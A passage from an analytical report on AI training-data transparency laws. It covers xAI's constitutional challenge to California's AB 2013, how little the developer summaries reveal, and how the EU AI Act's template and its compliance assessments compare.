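The trade secret claim failed because xAI described AI companies in general and gave too little detail about its own data. xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" but argued that the differences matter. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Courts in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, require an owner to identify a trade secret precisely enough to separate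 it from common knowledge in the field. Bernal said it was "not lost on the Court" that a dataset could be a trade secret. xAI can try again with specifics, and courts can seal such evidence.

The vagueness claim was also premature. Bernal observed that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint with no apparent difficulty.

Compelled speech was harder for the state. Bernal's reasoning went in four steps:

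1. AB 2013 makes companies speak directly to the public. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to such a law, which means that the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. Few laws survive this test.
2. Commercial speech gets less protection. The usual signs are that the speech is an advertisement, refers to a product and has an economic motive, but these fit poorly when the government forces a company to speak. Bernal instead followed a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision on an Oregon drug-pricing law and asked whether the information would help people in an actual or potential transaction. He found that it would, because people could use it to compare AI models.
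3. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under a test from the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision. The state must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without going further than necessary.
4. Bernal thought it strained credulity to argue that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from its training data. He found too little evidence to decide whether the law went further than necessary.

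He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this claim, but to suspend a law this early in a case, a company has to show that it will probably win. The ruling went against xAI but left the constitutional question open.

### The appeal

xAI appealed in March, and its opening brief in May called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno reported in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The company wants strict scrutiny. It set out its reasoning most fully in its Supreme Court brief, which attacked the Oregon decision that Bernal had relied on. If a state's interest is simply to inform consumers, xAI argued, every disclosure law will advance that interest, and the test will never stop anything. A state could make Hermès explain its handbag prices, or make a carmaker reveal whether it privately thinks a competitor's car is better.

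This is the most serious objection in the case, because California needs to say where its power to demand information stops. One possible limit is that the information must be factual. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertising, the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if the requirement was reasonable and not unduly burdensome. A dataset's size and source fit that description far better than a carmaker's private opinion of its rivals. xAI replies that *Zauderer* covers only the correction of misleading advertisements. The Ninth Circuit has rejected that reading, though the Supreme Court could adopt it.

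California also wants the more lenient standard. Bonta described the disclosures as "classic commercial speech" in July, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Transparency Coalition is not a party to the case, but it joined the brief that Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology filed on 22 July with a group of 28 scholars and civil society organisations. The signatories compare AB 2013 to an ingredient label and note that xAI itself likened training data to ingredients when arguing its trade secret claim in court.

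In their brief, the supporters of AB 2013 also address a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling that is an awkward precedent for them. X, Musk's social media company, persuaded the court that California could not make it report how it moderated categories such as hate speech. The supporters argue that describing datasets, unlike explaining an approach to hate speech, does not require a company to take a position on a political controversy, and that the company can choose its own words. This distinction seems sound for most of the twelve items, but it is less clear for the two about a developer's purposes, which xAI singled out.

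A broad ruling for xAI would affect much more than training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that strict scrutiny could endanger the safety disclosures that California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would do less damage to other laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the group whose brief the coalition joined, told Transformer he expected the courts to favour California.

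The Supreme Court may change the law first. On 22 June it asked the federal government whether it should hear the Oregon drug-pricing case. The Court makes only about a dozen such requests each term, and Morgan, in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech* (2026), reads this one as a sign of interest. If the Court overturned the Oregon decision, Bernal's reasoning would lose its main support. California's allies say older Ninth Circuit rulings would be enough to uphold AB 2013.

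The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, the question xAI had pressed since the spring. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must still comply with AB 2013. Winning the appeal would bring xAI only temporary relief, because the appeal concerns the refused injunction and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit rules.

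## How much does disclosure reveal, and whom does it help?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have posted training data summaries under AB 2013. The summaries are so general that they mostly confirm what outsiders already assumed.

### What the developers posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs covering all the company's systems. Google also uses one brief statement for everything from Search to Gemini, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. Anthropic's summary is longer, and Johnston quotes much of it in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*. The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers with those in xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the company wrote for a parallel EU law that requires developers to fill in a set template.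 Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Item | OpenAI (California) | Anthropic (California) | xAI (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, human trainers | The web, bought datasets, labelling services, users who opted in | Public data, licensed text and images, other third parties, users |
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images |
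| Collection period | From about 2018, continuing | "Varies by model version" | January 2024 to June 2026 for its web crawler |
| Copyrighted material | May be present | May be present | Some licensed from copyright holders |
| Personal or consumer information | May be present | Consumer information may be present | Filtered to reduce personal information |
| Synthetic data | Yes | Mentions "internal generation" | Yes, from Grok and internal models |

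Google is the most direct about personal information, acknowledging that some of its datasets include it. Anthropic writes that its data may include consumer information "to the extent such information is present". Johnston points out that this is true of any dataset.

Some of the answers are also doubtful. Anthropic's figure of "billions" is probably far too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Johnston guesses that the figure is too low by a factor of at least 10,000. OpenAI gives 2021 as the year it first used its datasets, but it had already described GPT-3's training data in 2020. The date makes sense only if it refers to the systems that AB 2013 covers.

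For the collection period, Anthropic refers readers to the document published with each model. Johnston checked the one for Claude Opus 4.7 and found neither the collection period nor the date Anthropic first used the data, both of which AB 2013 requires. Johnston also argues that Claude wrote the summary, citing an AI detector that classified all of it as machine-written. The missing dates matter more, since a machine-written summary could still be accurate and complete. Despite these faults, Johnston thinks Anthropic's summary may be the best of those the large developers have posted.

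Other sources reveal more about Anthropic's use of books than its summary does. In 2024 the company hired Tom Turvey to obtain "all the books in the world" for scanning, but the summary mentions only web scraping and commercial suppliers. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, a separate page about privacy, does list "physical texts" among the company's possible sources. Litigation also exposed the company's downloads of pirated books, which the summary doesn't mention. If Anthropic trained a model covered by AB 2013 on those books, the omission is serious.

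### An illustrator's search

Suppose an illustrator wants to know whether OpenAI trained a model on one of her drawings. She can learn from the company's summary that it uses images and that some of its data may be under copyright, but AB 2013 gives her no right to ask for more.

xAI's European summary takes her slightly further. It lists "visual art works" and "social media images" among its sources and names the company's crawler, the program that copies web pages. She could look for that crawler in her own website's access logs. A visit would show that xAI had fetched the page but not that it had trained on the drawing. The absence of a visit would prove little, because xAI could have found a copy on another site or bought one from a supplier.

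She could also try to make the model reproduce the drawing. If it didn't, she couldn't rule out that the developer had used it, because models can retain material that users never extract. A close match would be better evidence, though not always proof. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* cites research in which language models completed passages word for word without having trained on them.

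She needs a yes-or-no answer about one drawing, which the paper calls "membership access". The paper found no current policy that requires developers to provide this. The coalition's proposed verification request would give her that access for her own content. For now, her remaining option is to sue and ask the court to let her inspect the data, as a federal court allowed in a case against OpenAI. She would have to begin the lawsuit without knowing whether she had a claim.

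A Hungarian publisher, Like Company, ran into this problem when it sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the EU's highest court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and that the questions about training were therefore hypothetical and inadmissible. The opinion treated the questions about Gemini's answers as admissible because the chatbot had presumably drawn on the articles to produce them.

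### Three gaps, and the evidence from food labels

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by ten Stanford researchers, explains dead ends like these more generally. It identifies three gaps in disclosure laws, including a "specification gap" between what legislators want to achieve and the information they require. The paper matches each aim with the least disclosure that would serve it, and the table applies four of these matches to AB 2013.

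| Aim | Minimum disclosure needed | Required by AB 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| Learn whether the data includes personal information | A description | Yes |
| Learn whether the developer licensed its data | A description | Yes, in general terms |
| Learn whether a particular person or work is in the data | An answer about that item | No |
| Check whether the data represents the population | A large random sample, or all of it | No |

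The same problem affects scorecards such as Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which California's supporters cited in the xAI appeal. The paper accepts that such an index lets people compare developers, but objects that the benefit of each disclosure is unclear. Even full access to the training data would not show whether a model is fair, because a developer can compensate for unrepresentative data by giving some examples more weight.

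The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what the rule requires and what companies do. The paper illustrates it with nutrition labels, the coalition's favourite analogy. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture both stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. These figures are old, but they show that a legal duty to tell the truth is not enough to make labels accurate. Labels may still be useful to shoppers.

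Training data summaries are harder to check than food labels. A laboratory can measure the vitamin C in a carton of juice, but nobody can work out the size or licensing of a dataset by questioning the finished model. This weakens the coalition's hope that competitors will sue dishonest developers. The juice company POM Wonderful could sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice because anyone could examine the drink, whereas an AI company can't examine its rival's data.

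The penalties also give developers little reason to be candid. Violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, the likely route for enforcing AB 2013, carry civil penalties of up to $2,500 each. Anthropic settled claims about its training data for $1.5 billion. A developer with something to hide may therefore break the disclosure law rather than give copyright owners evidence. Private claimants also have little incentive to sue under this law. They must show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose, and they can win only a court order or the return of what they lost. An artist who suspects copying would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

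The last gap, the "impact gap", lies between disclosure and any improvement in how developers behave. To close it, buyers have to understand the information and have a better product to switch to, and developers have to change their data instead of their wording. After the United States made companies declare sesame as an allergen on food labels, more products listed it, because over-reporting it was less risky for companies than leaving it out. AI developers can similarly protect themselves by writing that their data "may include" copyrighted or personal material.

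Judge Bernal expected consumers to use the disclosures to compare models, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries give them little to compare. Buyers who object to training on copyrighted text would also have no alternative if every good writing model learned from it. Disclosure is more promising for image generators, because Bria AI reports training its Bria 3.2 model only on licensed data, and a summary can help buyers find such a product. The paper predicts that most of the benefit will come through journalists, researchers and nonprofits who can interpret the documents for everyone else.

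### The EU's stricter rule

The EU's AI Act avoids several of AB 2013's weaknesses. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data on a common template. The European Commission's AI Office enforces this requirement, and fines for breaking the Act's transparency rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The template asks developers to list large public datasets and the top 10% of the web domains they crawled. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether the 10% applied to each type of content or overall.

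The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin has been checking whether developers comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the template into 242 checks, such as whether a developer named its crawler. It scores each check 0, 0.5 or 1 and averages the results into two grades, giving important items more weight. The "transparency" grade measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the "usefulness" grade measures whether people can find, understand and act on it. The researchers had no access to private training data, so a high grade doesn't prove that a summary is true.

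In January 2026 they found only four summaries, none from a leading developer. The best, for the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In response to the template's question about public data, Microsoft had written that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". In late March, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still reported four providers with summaries, all small or open-source.

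The number of published summaries rose quickly as enforcement approached. The summaries for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 all date from July 2026, shortly before the AI Office gained its powers on 2 August. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, including some from the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. The threat of fines probably explains much of the increase, since the duty to publish had already existed for a year.

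The lab still lists 46 models without a summary, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The list is preliminary, and some of these models may be variants that an existing summary covers. Summaries for models released before August 2025 are not due until August 2027.

The quality of disclosure has improved much less than the quantity. No model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has a transparency grade above C+, and most of their usefulness grades are D+. The French company Pleias received A+ for both. In August, AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. xAI's entry lists only categories, such as "community sites" and "region-specific portals". It also names no large public datasets, which the template asks for as well.

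A more detailed template helps. It made xAI give size ranges for its text, image, audio and video data and say when its crawler had been active. But developers can still answer the easy questions and evade those that would let an outsider trace a particular work.

### Copyright, safety and privacy

A summary of training data helps copyright owners mainly if the law already gives them a claim, and a fair use ruling would take that claim away. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* therefore calls disclosure necessary but not sufficient.

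AI Accountability Lab found that the summaries mentioned none of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits over AI training. Reddit, for example, sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments, but the lab found nothing in Anthropic's EU summaries about which sites the company had scraped. The EU template also asks developers how they respect owners' opt-outs from data mining. xAI answers that it "respects opt-out signals", but website owners can't check this because xAI hasn't published a list of the domains it scraped.

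The Stanford researchers could find abuse images in LAION-5B only because the dataset was open. A developer with a private collection of scraped images might have the same problem without outsiders knowing. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their data, but not what they found, and Johnston criticises the law for not requiring any disclosure about dangerous material.

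The EU template does include a question about illegal content. xAI answers that it uses filters, keyword rules and automated classifiers, but doesn't mention child abuse images or say how much it removed. So neither kind of summary would have exposed what the researchers found in LAION-5B. It is also hard to trace such a discovery to particular models, because most providers name well-known collections such as Common Crawl without giving the version, as AI Accountability Lab notes.

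A statement that training data may include personal information gives people very few ways to protect their privacy. They could avoid the product, but the large developers' statements are so similar that they might have to avoid all of those developers' products. OpenAI lets users keep their own content out of training and accepts requests to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses, which is not the same as removing it from the training data. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* says people may object or ask for deletion, but that these rights are "limited" and acting on requests about training data is complex. A regulator can make better use of the statement because it may have the power to ask what information the developer holds and where it came from.

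### Making the summaries checkable

Outside auditors could confidentially compare a summary with the datasets, so competitors would learn nothing new. The work would need expertise that government agencies mostly lack, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. The paper recommends giving one agency clear responsibility and enough money, and making penalties proportionate to the violation.

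It also discusses technical checks. Artists could add imperceptible patterns to their work that would show up in the output of a model trained on it. This would not help with drawings already online, and a developer might find a way to remove the patterns. A developer could also register a digital fingerprint of its dataset before training and later prove that it had used nothing else. Such proofs are not yet practical for large models, and even a trivial change to a document changes its fingerprint.

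Some supporters of disclosure think weak summaries are worth having for now. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues concede that the EU template has significant shortcomings but call it "our best chance" of seeing what goes into the leading models. They add that if small open-source teams can complete the template properly, well-funded companies can too.

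This argument is strongest where a regulator follows up. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. The office is also investigating compliance with the summary requirement. It can compare a vague entry with the template's question and demand a better answer, whereas AB 2013 gives California no template for such a comparison.
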